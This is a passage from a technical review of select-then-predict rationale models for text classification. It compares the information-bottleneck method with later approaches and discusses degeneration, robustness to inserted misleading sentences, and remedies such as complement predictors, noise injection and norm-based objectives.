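The bottleneck again outperforms Sparse Norm-C in every comparison. The paper reports a relative improvement of 5 to 80%, but the range calculated from the test scores is about 1 to 35%.

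The model with no selector has an agreement score, and it is the highest one on MultiRC and Movie Reviews. Paranjape and colleagues do not explain how they calculated it, but the numbers are consistent with counting the whole text as the rationale. In FEVER, people marked 20% of the text, so the whole text has a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%. This gives a token F1 of 33, close to the reported 33.7. The same calculation gives 30 for MultiRC, where the reported figure is 29.1.

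If this reading is right, one can also estimate the score of random selection. When a selector picks a random share s of the text and people marked a share g, token F1 is about 2sg/(s + g). The last column applies this formula, with each dataset's π as s and g calculated from the full-text score. The bottleneck model scores more than twice as high as random selection on FEVER and BeerAdvocate, only a little higher on MultiRC, BoolQ and Evidence Inference, and no higher on Movie Reviews.

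The result for Movie Reviews is weak evidence that the model's rationales resemble human ones. The selector may still have learned something, because reviewers repeat themselves, and a selector can find sentences that reveal the verdict without finding the ones an annotator chose.

IOU F1 looks better partly because Paranjape and colleagues use a match threshold of 0.1 instead of ERASER's 0.5, and long selections reach 0.1 easily. If an annotator marks one twelve-word passage in the 100-word ferry review, a model that selects the whole review has an overlap of 0.12, which counts as a match at 0.1 but not at 0.5. This probably explains why the full text scores 47.3 on Movie Reviews.

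### Hitting the target length

The strongest claim for the bottleneck is that the user can set the length of the rationale. To test this, Paranjape and colleagues sampled masks from the trained selectors 100 times and measured the average share of sentences selected. In the table, the reported spread is for the number of sentences selected, and the last column gives the standard deviation expected if each sentence were selected independently with probability π.

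| Dataset | Target π | Sparse Norm-C | Bottleneck | Most sentences per text | Reported spread, bottleneck | Spread from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 10 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| MultiRC | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 15 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 36 | 3.02 | 2.94 |
| BoolQ | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 25 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 20 | 1.61 | 1.79 |

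The bottleneck model was always within 0.02 of the target, while Sparse Norm-C fell far short on three datasets. This is an advantage for someone who wants rationales of a certain average length. Sparse Norm-C's shortfall may not be a failure, though, because its π is only a maximum. In BoolQ, people marked under 7% of the text, so a rate of 0.04 is closer to the human rate than 0.22.

An average close to π is also little evidence of good selection, since a selector that ignored the text could hit the target perfectly. Nor does the spread show that the selector adapts to each text, although Paranjape and colleagues cite it as evidence because it is larger than for Sparse Norm-C on all five datasets. Random draws vary more at a rate of 0.22 than at 0.04, whatever the text contains. The paper labels the spread as a variance, but the figures are very close to the standard deviations that chance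 alone would produce. If they are standard deviations, they suggest that many selection probabilities stayed near π, as the formula predicts for a KL weight of 1. The match could be a coincidence, because texts differ in length and the calculation uses the maximum length.

The prediction and agreement scores don't test length control, because every model must select the same fixed share of sentences at test time. The scores depend instead on how the model ranks sentences and how well its predictor works with the selected ones. The fixed share can even hurt a model that selected less in training. On BoolQ, where a passage has 25 sentences, Sparse Norm-C had a selection rate of 0.04, so its predictor usually trained on one sentence but received five at test time. Some of the bottleneck's lead on BoolQ may come from this mismatch. The mismatch can't fully explain the bottleneck's advantage,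 though, because it also led by 1.4 points on FEVER and 2.2 on Movie Reviews, where the two models selected similar amounts in training.

Paranjape and colleagues also varied π on FEVER. For both the bottleneck model and Sparse Norm-C, longer rationales led to more accurate predictions but agreed less with human rationales. The bottleneck model predicted more accurately than Sparse Norm-C throughout.

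### How much the results depend on human rationales

Paranjape and colleagues call these models unsupervised because none of them trained on annotated rationales. However, the researchers used annotated rationales in the validation data to choose π and the baselines' penalty weights. For BeerAdvocate, only the test set has annotations, so they tuned the settings on the same reviews that they used for the final scores. This probably makes the beer scores too high for all the models. The comparison between the models is less affected, since they all benefited from the same kind of tuning. Still, someone with no annotations could not have chosen these settings.

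In another experiment, the selector learned directly from human rationales for 25% of the training examples. The next table lists label F1, then IOU F1. The pipeline is a supervised baseline that separately trains a selector, using human rationales, and a predictor.

| Dataset | Bottleneck, no rationales | 25% of rationales | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 84.7 / 45.5 | 88.8 / 66.6 | 85.0 / 81.7 |
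| MultiRC | 62.1 / 24.3 | 66.4 / 54.4 | 63.3 / 41.6 |
| Movie Reviews | 84.0 / 39.6 | 85.4 / 43.4 | 86.0 / 15.7 |
| BoolQ | 65.2 / 16.5 | 63.4 / 32.3 | 62.3 / 31.5 |
| Evidence Inference | 46.3 / 10.0 | 46.7 / 13.3 | 70.8 / 53.9 |

On FEVER and MultiRC, a quarter of the rationale annotations was enough to bring the score within a point of the full-text model's. This is useful because marking rationales is expensive. Paranjape and colleagues also count BoolQ as a success, but the score there fell from 65.2 to 63.4, compared with 65.6 for the full-text model.

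These gains are not evidence for the information bottleneck, because the model that achieved them does not use it. The supervised objective drops the KL penalty and replaces it with

γ Σⱼ −m̂ⱼ log p(mⱼ|x),

where m̂ⱼ is 1 if people marked sentence j, and γ is a weight. The sum includes only marked sentences. In the ferry review it would raise the probabilities of sentences 4 and 9 but would do nothing to lower the other eight. A selector could bring this term to zero by selecting everything, so the length of the final rationale comes from the fixed share at test time. The experiment shows the value of human rationales. It can't show whether the KL penalty would have added anything, since no version combines the two.

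### Where the model went wrong

Paranjape and colleagues describe three of the model's mistakes. In the first, a review of *Babe: Pig in the City* praises the original *Babe* before calling the sequel painful to watch. The model selected the praise and predicted "positive". The other two come from FEVER. The model predicted that a text supported the claim that unforced labour is a reason for human trafficking, apparently because the text mentions forced labour. It also predicted support for the claim that the Atlanta metropolitan area is in south Georgia, and the researchers suspect it confused several similar place names.

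The rationale helps in the *Babe* case because a reader can see that the evidence concerns the wrong film. In the trafficking case, the rationale is well chosen, since the selected text contradicts the claim, but it does not show how the predictor still reached the wrong answer.

### Adding misleading sentences

A selector should be able to protect the predictor from irrelevant text by leaving it out. Chen, He and colleagues tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) on a bottleneck model, on SPECTRA, and on an ordinary full-text BERT. They added a sentence to each test document without changing the correct answer. Random words and unrelated sentences from Wikipedia lowered the scores by only one or two points. The most damaging additions resembled the real evidence, such as "The tea looks fabulous" in a negative beer review.

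The table shows scores before and after this attack, averaged over insertion at the start and at the end. The scores are accuracies, except for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset measured by F1. The hotel-review task is to judge the guest's opinion of cleanliness.

| Dataset | Share selected | Full text | Bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 40% | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
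| MultiRC | 20% | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 70% | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | 10% | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | 15% | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the rationale models lost fewer points on four of the five datasets, but after the attack the bottleneck model scored clearly higher than the full-text model only on FEVER and beer. On MultiRC the two scores were nearly the same, and on SQuAD the bottleneck model lost fewer points because it had a lower score before the attack.

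The information-bottleneck model did much worse than the full-text model on the hotel reviews because of the wording of the added sentence. When the sentence described a car as "clean" or "dirty", the selector included the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" or "new". On the beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from the added sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. The selector had evidently learned to pick words that matter for cleanliness regardless of what they describe. Because it passes so little text to the predictor, one misleading word can make up a large part of the predictor's input.

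The position of a misleading sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, one at the end lowered the bottleneck model's score from 77.1 to 72.1, and one at the start lowered it to 40.9.

Chen and colleagues found that when the added misleading sentence came first in a FEVER document, the selector chose it 56% of the time. Accuracy was 91.1% when the rationale included human-marked evidence and left out the misleading sentence, and 73.6% when it included the misleading sentence and left out the evidence. Protection therefore depends on the selector excluding the added sentence, which it often failed to do.

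Training on human rationales did not make the model more robust to attack. Chen and colleagues kept the KL penalty and added a supervised term. The resulting model was more accurate than the unsupervised one on ordinary text, but it lost more points under attack on all three datasets where they tried it. On FEVER, for example, its score fell from 90.2 to 81.4. On MultiRC, it selected the misleading sentence in 58.7% of cases, compared with 35.8% without supervision. The researchers got better results by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training document and penalising the selector for choosing them. With this change, the unsupervised bottleneck model scored 87.0 on FEVER under attack, almost the same as on clean text.

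The experiment is also an independent comparison of the bottleneck with SPECTRA. On clean text, the bottleneck model did better on FEVER, MultiRC and SQuAD, the three datasets with sentence-level selection, and slightly worse on the two where the models select words. The two methods differ in more than the length term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues did not test Sparse Norm-C.

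They also chose their final models by prediction score instead of agreement with people, although they still used human rationales to set the selection rates. The bottleneck model's agreement on MultiRC was then only 15.8. Zhang and colleagues report that people marked 19.4% of the text in this dataset as rationale, so selecting a fifth of the sentences at random would score about 20. The setups differ in several ways, but the result suggests that the agreement Paranjape and colleagues found on MultiRC depended on tuning the model to agree with people.

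### Later comparisons

Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, compared several models on Movie Reviews. The information-bottleneck model had a token F1 of 27.5. A2R, a 2021 model that adds a second predictor during training, had 34.9. Their own version of A2R with BERT reached 36.4, which rose to 38.6 when they replaced some of the less important words in the rationale with random ones during training.

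The comparison is not fully direct, because Storek and colleagues copied the bottleneck's scores from the original paper instead of rerunning the model. They also list its label score of 84.0 as accuracy, although it is a weighted F1. Their models select 20% of the words, while the bottleneck model selected 40% of the sentences. Adjusting for length makes the bottleneck look worse, if anything, since a random 20% of the words would score only about 20.

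However, the ranking depends on the measure and the dataset. On Movie Reviews, the best model from Storek and colleagues has an IOU F1 of 34.4, also with a threshold of 0.1, below the bottleneck's 39.6. On their other two ERASER tasks, their best model has an F1 of 39.5 for FEVER and 23.8 for MultiRC, close to the bottleneck's 42.7 and 24.9. Storek and colleagues count sentences for these two tasks while Paranjape and colleagues count tokens, so small differences aren't meaningful, but neither task shows the large gap seen earlier on Movie Reviews.

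Zhang and colleagues retrained the bottleneck model, along with SPECTRA and three other select-then-predict models, on five datasets. They searched for short strings of words that change the rationale but not the prediction, and found some for every model. The attack changed the length of the bottleneck model's rationales much less than the others'. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the bottleneck model picks a fixed number of top-scoring words, whereas most of the others draw their masks at random. When the researchers drew the bottleneck model's masks at random too, its rationale length changed more. Steady length at test time therefore comes from the selection rule, which any model could use.

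Zhang and colleagues set the weight on the KL penalty to 0.01 instead of the original 1. This matters for the theory because it lets a selector move much further from π when a word helps the prediction.

Several newer models do not use the KL penalty. Two of the models in that comparison, FR and DR, instead penalise the distance from a target rate. The model that Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) present in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* does the same, and it translates the rationale into a small set of concepts before predicting the label.

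### Other uses of information limits in text models

*Learning from the Best* (Sha, Camburu and Lukasiewicz, 2021) controls what the rationale contains by using a second network, which solves the task without giving a rationale, to guide a select-then-predict model. An adversarial technique, in which networks train against each other, compares the information that the two models extract. A difference indicates that the selector has missed something useful or included too much. A language model also steers the selector towards fluent extracts. Sha and colleagues report that the approach works on a sentiment task and three legal tasks. This guide addresses the content of the rationale more directly than a KL penalty on the mask does, but it requires training another network.

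*Attending via both Fine-tuning and Compressing* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applies the bottleneck to attention weights. The model uses the attention weights to combine the word vectors into one vector, then compresses that vector by adding noise, as Alemi and colleagues did with images. Training alternates between improving the word vectors and improving the attention. Across eight datasets, average accuracy with BERT was 87.3%, compared with 86.5% for plain attention. Unlike the mask penalty, the method limits information about the content. However, it yields no rationale in the strict sense, because every word keeps some weight and the classifier can therefore use the whole text.

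To check whether the attention weights pick out important words, Zhou and colleagues deleted the five highest-weighted words from each text and measured how far accuracy fell. With a recurrent network on TREC, a set of short questions, accuracy fell by 37.2 points for the new attention, 31.0 for plain attention and 19.4 for random deletions. With BERT on the two-label Stanford Sentiment Treebank, it fell by 41.5 points in all three cases. Sentences there average 19 words, so removing any five can ruin them. They measured these drops on a separate classifier without the new attention, so the test shows which words matter for the task, not which ones their own model used.

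## When selector and predictor agree on uninformative words

A select-then-predict model can meet its length target, predict labels accurately and still produce useless rationales. In this failure, called degeneration, the selector and predictor come to use a meaningless word as a signal for the label.

Suppose a training set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and every review contains full stops. A word-level selector starts with random weights. By chance it picks a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, and the other words it picks are useless. Training can then go wrong as follows:

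1. Of the reviews with a selected full stop, 60% are positive. The predictor learns to give "positive" a probability of 0.6 when it receives a full stop and 0.4 when it does not.
2. This changes the feedback to the selector. In a positive review, selecting the full stop lowers the cross-entropy from 0.92 to 0.51 nats. In a negative review, selecting it raises the cross-entropy by the same amount.
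3. The selector has the whole review available, so it can learn to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It selects the full stop more often in the positive reviews and less often in the negative ones, and the predictor becomes more confident in the signal.

Training usually aims to maximise I(Y;Z), the mutual information between the label and the rationale. Researchers call this the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, and in practice they pursue it by lowering the predictor's cross-entropy. At the start of the example, the presence or absence of the full stop carries only 0.03 bits about the label. Once the selector picks it in 90 positive and 10 negative reviews, it carries 0.53 bits. If the selector picks it in every positive review and no negative one, it carries 1 bit, the most that any rationale can carry about a balanced binary label. Sentences 4 and 9 of the ferry review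 could carry no more information than this, and a length penalty would favour the full stop because it is shorter.

Storek and colleagues give two further reasons why a high I(Y;Z) does not guarantee a convincing rationale. The training data may contain misleading correlations, and the networks may have biases from pre-training.

### How selection creates a correlation

Liu and colleagues analyse this problem in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. They call a pattern T trivial if it is independent of the label in the data, so that P(Y|T) = P(Y). The full stop is trivial in this sense, because half of the reviews that contain one are positive. But the predictor trains on text that a particular selector g has chosen, so it learns from P(Y,Z|g) instead of P(Y,Z). Independence in the data does not carry over to the selected text:

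Y ⊥ Z does not imply Y ⊥ Z | g.

In the example, the probability of "positive" given a full stop is 0.5 in the data and 0.6 in the selections. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overlooked this difference and treated the selected pairs as if they came from P(Y,Z). In a beer review that they admit they cherry-picked, the basic select-then-predict model selected only a full stop and correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance.

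The selector computes Z from the whole review, so once it selects full stops only in positive reviews, the selected text does reveal the label. This information comes from the selector's choice, not from the meaning of the selected text, so a more careful estimate of the mutual information would not solve the problem.

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily a predictor learns from useless text, using beer reviews labelled positive or negative for aroma. They trained a selector on the length and continuity penalties alone, so it picked about 10% of each review roughly at random. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. The predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate when given the same selections, compared with 50% for guessing.

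They conclude that the random selections contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned trivial patterns. The 58% may understate the sentiment in them, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. But the first predictor did not generalise well to the validation reviews, which supports their conclusion.

This demonstrates overfitting more than degeneration. The selector had no feedback about the label, so nothing trained it to choose different words in positive and negative reviews. The predictor probably memorised accidental combinations of words, since it received about 14 words from each of some 30,000 reviews. The result still matters for joint training, because the selector learns from the predictor's errors on the training data. If a predictor can fit almost any selection, its errors do little to push the selector towards a better one. FRESH avoids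 this problem because its predictor's errors don't affect the selection.

### Checking the leftover text

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues added a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected text. The selector has to help the main predictor and make the complement predictor fail. If L_p and L_c are the cross-entropies of the main and complement predictors, the selector pays an extra penalty of

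max(0, L_p − L_c + h),

where h is the required gap. Suppose h is 0.5 nats and the main predictor's cross-entropy is 0.05. If the selector passes on only a full stop, the complement still contains sentences 4 and 9, so L_c is also about 0.05 and the penalty is 0.5. If the selector passes on sentences 4 and 9, the complement predictor can only guess. L_c rises to 0.69, and the penalty disappears.

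The penalty pushes evidence into the rationale, but it does not make the predictor use it. The selector could give the predictor sentences 4 and 9 along with a full stop that signals the label. The rationale would look right even though the predictor relied on the full stop. The penalty also gives the selector little guidance when a review contains too much evidence to fit in a short rationale.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, keep the idea but use one network for all three jobs. The network classifies the full text and also outputs a mask for each class, with values between 0 and 1. For the correct class, training creates two altered copies of the text:

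- The rationale copy is m · x + (1 − m) · b, where b is an uninformative vector such as the one for padding.
- The complement copy is (1 − m) · x + m · b.

The same network then classifies both copies. One loss rewards masks that let the network predict the correct label from the rationale copy. The other penalises masks when the network, given the complement copy, still assigns the correct class a probability above a small threshold. These losses adjust only the masks. The classifier is trained on complete reviews, where full stops don't indicate the label, so the selector cannot cause it to associate a full stop with "positive". The masks also change smoothly, so random sampling is unnecessary.

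Brinner and Zarrieß compared the methods on film reviews and on INAS, a set of 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology, where the task is to identify which of ten hypotheses a study addresses. In the table, token F1 measures how well the words a method selects match the words people marked, when it selects as many as they did. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the probability of the correct label as the highest-scoring words are removed.

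| Method | Film reviews: label F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | INAS: label F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 93.0 | 50.8 | 0.21 | 75.3 | 27.0 | 0.37 |
| Complement predictor | 95.5 | 46.5 | 0.35 | 70.3 | 28.6 | 0.47 |
| Single network | 97.5 | 54.4 | 0.85 | 77.7 | 41.6 | 0.70 |

The complement predictor improved comprehensiveness on both datasets, as intended, but it lowered agreement with human annotators on the film reviews and worsened label prediction on INAS. The single network did best on every measure in the table. Some of its advantage may come from other changes. Its masks tend to cover long passages, as human annotators' selections do, and unlike the other two models, it can give separate rationales for separate hypotheses.

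The single network has a different weakness, which is that its classifier never trains on the blended copies, so a mask might exploit how the classifier happens to react to unfamiliar input. Brinner and Zarrieß acknowledge that optimising inputs this way can produce strange artefacts. They expect training on many texts to reduce the problem, because accidental effects tend to differ between texts.

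Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Forward Once*, blame the two-stage design itself. They argue that a rationale should support a prediction without having to produce it. Their model keeps the full text in its early layers and removes unimportant words in its middle layers, and the remaining words form the rationale. This makes the prediction depend less on a bad early selection. But the remaining words have already exchanged information with the removed ones, so the removed words can still influence the prediction, which a strict select-then-predict model prevents.

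### Settling for each other's poor choices

Degeneration needs a signal that separates the classes, but joint training can also get stuck on text that is only weak evidence. Suppose an untrained selector mostly passes on plot sentences, and the predictor learns that stories about customs officers are slightly more often negative. If the selector then picks sentence 4, the predictor can only guess, because it has been trained on almost no verdicts. The table shows possible cross-entropies, in nats, for the ferry review.

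| | Predictor trained on plot sentences | Predictor trained on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Selector passes on the plot | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Selector passes on the verdict | 0.69 | 0.05 |

From the top left, the loss rises if either network changes alone. It falls only if both change together, and gradient descent may never make that joint change. In 2021, Yu and colleagues named this problem interlocking. Jiang and colleagues describe it as the predictor overfitting to meaningless selections from a selector that has barely begun to learn. Degeneration is therefore one possible outcome of interlocking. The high loss in the plot example at least shows that something is wrong, but with a perfect full-stop signal, the loss would not reveal the problem.

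To address this, Yu and colleagues proposed A2R, which adds a second predictor that receives every word, weighted by the selector's attention scores. This predictor can start to learn from sentence 4 even if the sentence has a low weight, and the predictor's gradient can raise that weight. Another loss term penalises disagreement between the two predictors, so what the second one learns also reaches the first, which receives only the rationale.

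The evidence for A2R is mixed. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) cite scores from a 2023 paper in which A2R with BERT had a token F1 of 34.3 on beer appearance, against 25.2 for the basic model. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* cites the same paper but gives the scores as 25.9 for A2R and 20.0 for the basic model. A2R is ahead in both versions, but the size of the gain is uncertain. In the tests by Brinner and Zarrieß, A2R agreed slightly less with people than the basic model did on both datasets, and its label F1 on INAS was 65.4, almost ten points lower than the basic model's. A second predictor helps the selector leave a bad starting point, but the main predictor still trains on the selected text and can learn a code.

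### Sharing an encoder

FR (folded rationalization), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives the selector and the predictor the same encoder, the part of a network that turns words into vectors. Because the encoder has to process complete reviews for the selector as well as short extracts for the predictor, it can't specialise in whatever odd extracts the selector produces early in training.

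Liu and colleagues describe FR as the strongest of the earlier remedies for degeneration. In their tests on the beer reviews with a selection rate of about 20%, FR raised the basic model's token F1 from 49.8 to 69.4 for aroma and from 72.1 to 80.2 for appearance, but lowered it from 58.8 to 51.7 for palate. It was also slightly worse than the basic model on palate at 30%. Sharing an encoder makes a code harder to learn but does not rule it out, because the predictor's own final layer can still connect a full stop with a positive label.

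### Disturbing the signal with random words

Storek and colleagues inject noise during training to make uninformative words unreliable as signals. Their method replaces some words of the rationale with random ones before the predictor receives it. The chance of replacement depends on a word's TF-IDF score, which is high if the word is frequent in this document but rare in others. The highest-scoring word always stays, and the lowest-scoring words are the most likely to be replaced. A parameter p sets the average chance of replacement. If p = 0.2 and a full stop's score is twice as far below the maximum as the average word's, the full stop would be replaced 40% of the time.

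A selector could get around this by repeating the signal. If it sends the predictor three full stops, the chance of losing all three is 0.4³, or about 6%. The noise therefore means a code needs more tokens, but doesn't prevent one.

Storek and colleagues expected noise to matter most for powerful selectors, which are better at finding a code, and their results support this. They trained a version of A2R on a large set of film reviews, with the selector's BERT weights either fixed or fine-tuned. Adding noise raised the fine-tuned selector's token F1 from 27.6 to 33.3, moving it ahead of the fixed selector, which rose only from 30.0 to 30.5. Label accuracy for the fine-tuned selector also rose, from 82.4% to 87.9%, and its standard deviation over five runs fell from 8.6 to 1.8 points.

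The noise had mixed results on other datasets. It raised agreement on FEVER by 2.8 points but lowered label accuracy from 82.1% to 78.2%. On MultiRC, agreement rose by 4.5 points but remained only slightly better than choosing sentences at random. The best noise level ranged from 0.05 on FEVER to 0.3 on MultiRC. The method also assumes that common words are unimportant. For example, a person had marked "the film is cast perfectly" in one review, but the model trained with noise omitted "film" from its rationale.

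Liu and colleagues, in *Breaking Free from MMI*, added noise to a basic model built on a small recurrent network and averaged the results of five runs. Token F1 fell slightly on three of four datasets and rose by 0.1 on the fourth. This fits the finding that noise helps powerful selectors most, but it also means the method is not a general solution.

### Attacking the predictor

If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, selecting a full stop from a negative review will make it misclassify that review. Liu and colleagues use this weakness to train the predictor in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. A third network, the attacker, selects words from each review that push the predictor towards the wrong label. The predictor then trains to give each class the same probability when it receives the attacker's words. These two steps alternate throughout, alongside the ordinary training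 of the selector and predictor.

The obvious risk is that the attacker finds real evidence. A positive review may contain a complaint, and the predictor would then learn to treat the complaint as neutral. Liu and colleagues calculate what happens when the selector picks a phrase from positive reviews and the attacker picks the same phrase from negative ones. If the phrase occurs in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative reviews, the predictor's best probability for "positive" is

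1 − P₂ / (2(P₁ + P₂)).

For praise found in 60% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, this value is 0.93. It never falls below 0.75 as long as the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so the predictor keeps learning from real evidence.

The same formula shows that the attack weakens the code but does not eliminate it. A full stop occurs in every review, so P₁ and P₂ are both 1 and the best probability is 0.75, above the 0.5 that a meaningless word should give. A phrase that occurs only in positive reviews can still reach a probability of 1, so the selector now does better by choosing such a phrase where one is available.

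To test the method, Liu and colleagues measured how often the attacker could reverse the predicted label. It succeeded very often against the basic model, but only around 50% of the time after the predictor had trained against it, which they interpret as random guessing. The high rate does not prove that the basic model had learned trivial patterns, because many beer reviews praise one aspect and criticise another, and an attacker can select the criticism. The lower rate after training is also partly expected, because the predictor had trained against the same attacker.

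Agreement with people's word choices, measured by token F1, is a better test. The attacker raised the basic model's token F1 by 0.9 to 9.0 points and FR's by 1.8 to 6.9 points, with gains in all nine combinations of three beer aspects and three selection rates. The gains over FR suggest that sharing an encoder had left part of the problem unsolved. But each of these text results comes from a single random starting point.

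In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues used five starting points and a selection rate of about 15%, and found much smaller gains over the basic model, between 0.3 and 1.8 points on four datasets. The clearest benefit was in stability, with the standard deviation of token F1 on beer aroma falling from 10.4 to 2.5 points. The attacker may therefore be most useful for preventing occasional very bad runs.

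### Correlations already in the data

All of these remedies address correlations that the selector creates. A dataset can also contain misleading correlations before selection, such as those between a beer's ratings for different aspects. P(Y|T) then differs from P(Y) in the data itself, and an ordinary full-text classifier can learn the same shortcuts.

Shiyu Chang and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Invariant Rationalization* (2020). Their method requires training data from several environments, such as different websites or periods, and looks for rationales whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. One predictor receives only the rationale, and a second also receives the environment. Training penalizes the selector if knowing the environment improves the prediction.

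Suppose reviews that mention a two-hour running time are negative 80% of the time on one website and 40% of the time on another of equal size. Without the website as input, a predictor can do no better than assign a 60% probability to a negative review, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.67 nats. A predictor given the website can average 0.59 nats, and the gap of 0.08 nats counts against sentence 10. If sentences like "The script is dull" indicate a negative review 95% of the time on both websites, the website adds no information, so sentence 4 incurs no penalty.

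The method works only if the misleading correlation varies across environments. If long films were equally likely to get bad reviews everywhere, it would not penalize selecting sentence 10. It also does not prevent degeneration, because a full stop that signals "positive" can predict the label equally well on every website.

*Breaking Free from MMI* includes earlier published scores for this method. With BERT and a selection rate of 10%, its token F1 on beer appearance was 36.7 to the basic model's 25.2, but the two were nearly equal on aroma (33.2 and 32.0). On film reviews it scored 28.3, higher than the basic model's 24.1 but lower than A2R.

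Weakening correlations in the data does not prevent degeneration either. Liu and colleagues found that the basic model could still learn to rely on a full stop in beer reviews that Lei and colleagues had filtered to weaken the links between ratings. Inter_RAT, a 2023 method that adjusts statistically for correlations in the data, produced rationales that agreed less with people's than the basic model's did on all four text datasets in the five-run comparison. On beer appearance, for example, it scored 51.4, compared with 66.5 for the basic model. The researchers found its training very unstable, so this may not be a fair test of the idea, but the comparison provides no evidence that correcting for correlations also fixes the selector.

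### Replacing mutual information with a norm

Every remedy so far keeps I(Y;Z) as the selector's goal and adds something to it. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues propose dropping that goal. They argue that mutual information has diminishing returns. Once sentence 4 has made the verdict clear, adding sentence 9 barely improves the prediction, so the selector gets almost no reward for finding it.

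They demonstrate this with passages that people had marked in beer and hotel reviews. They replaced some of the marked words with random words from the same review and gave the mixture to a trained predictor. In the aroma reviews, once more than 60% of the words were real evidence, adding more improved accuracy and cross-entropy only slowly. In contrast, the norm of the encoder's output (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) grew faster as the share of evidence increased.

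The new method therefore trains the selector to minimise

−log ‖Enc(Z)‖,

where Enc(Z) is the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the rationale. The predictor still trains on cross-entropy. In theory, a trained network responds strongly to features it has learned and hardly at all to anything else, so a large norm indicates text that the network can use.

The argument has several gaps. Returns do not always diminish, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The words in "hardly dull", for example, might be weak evidence of the verdict separately but strong evidence together. Where returns do diminish, the remaining evidence is redundant for prediction, so missing it is a fault only if the rationale is supposed to be comprehensive.

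The theoretical argument for the norm also has gaps. Liu and colleagues reason that unfamiliar input is nearly at right angles to each direction the network has learned, so its output should be close to zero. But the norm combines responses in many directions, and small responses can add up. Take a layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs, each output with a weight vector of length 1. For a random input of length 1, each squared response averages 1/200, so the 200 squared responses add up to about 1, and the norm is also about 1. If the weights cover only 20 dimensions evenly, a well-matched input produces a norm of about 3.2. Noise therefore gives a smaller norm than familiar text, but not one near zero. The proof that the norm grows in proportion to the evidence assumes a single linear layer and equal contributions from every useful dimension. BERT's last step rescales each vector to a standard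 size, so the proof can't explain the results with BERT.

A large norm also shows only what the predictor has learned to use. If it has learned that a full stop means "positive", a full stop may well produce a large norm. The new objective could still reduce degeneration, but for a reason outside the theory. The selector's loss no longer contains the label, so if full stops produce a large norm, the selector gains by choosing them in both positive and negative reviews, and they then no longer predict the label.

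The experimental results are stronger than the theory. The table gives token F1 at a selection rate of about 15%, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in parentheses where Liu and colleagues report them.

| Method | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 66.5 (2.1) | 65.8 (10.4) | 46.8 (1.4) | 35.6 (0.8) |
| Noise injection | 65.6 (2.0) | 65.1 (6.6) | 46.3 (1.4) | 35.7 (0.6) |
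| Attacker | 67.1 (1.3) | 67.6 (2.5) | 47.1 (1.5) | 36.5 (0.7) |
| Norm | 72.7 (2.1) | 68.7 (1.1) | 48.6 (0.6) | 39.8 (0.6) |
| Norm and cross-entropy | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

The norm outperformed the other single objectives on all four datasets, with clear gains on appearance and cleanliness and small ones on aroma and service. (The paper reports a relative gain of 5.1% on service, but that figure uses the combined method's score. The gain from the norm alone is 3.2%.) Combining the norm with cross-entropy did better still, although it trains the selector on the label again and so restores the incentive to build a code. Liu and colleagues explain that cross-entropy guides the selector early in training, when it has found little evidence, and the norm guides it later. On these datasets, keeping mutual information alongside a second objective seems more useful than discarding it.

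They also tried the norm on photographs of birds, using a model that tells waterbirds from land birds. In one example, the basic model selected a little of the bird and a lot of the water, while the model with the norm selected the whole bird. Across the test images, agreement with the birds' outlines rose from an F1 of 35.0 to 49.1. The theory does not predict this improvement, because a network that has learned to use water as a shortcut should also respond strongly to water.

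## What the architecture guarantees about faithfulness, and what it does not

Degeneration is a failure of training, and better training makes it rarer. Calling a select-then-predict model faithful by construction is a stronger claim, because it means the design guarantees faithfulness regardless of how training went.

### What the predictor cannot use

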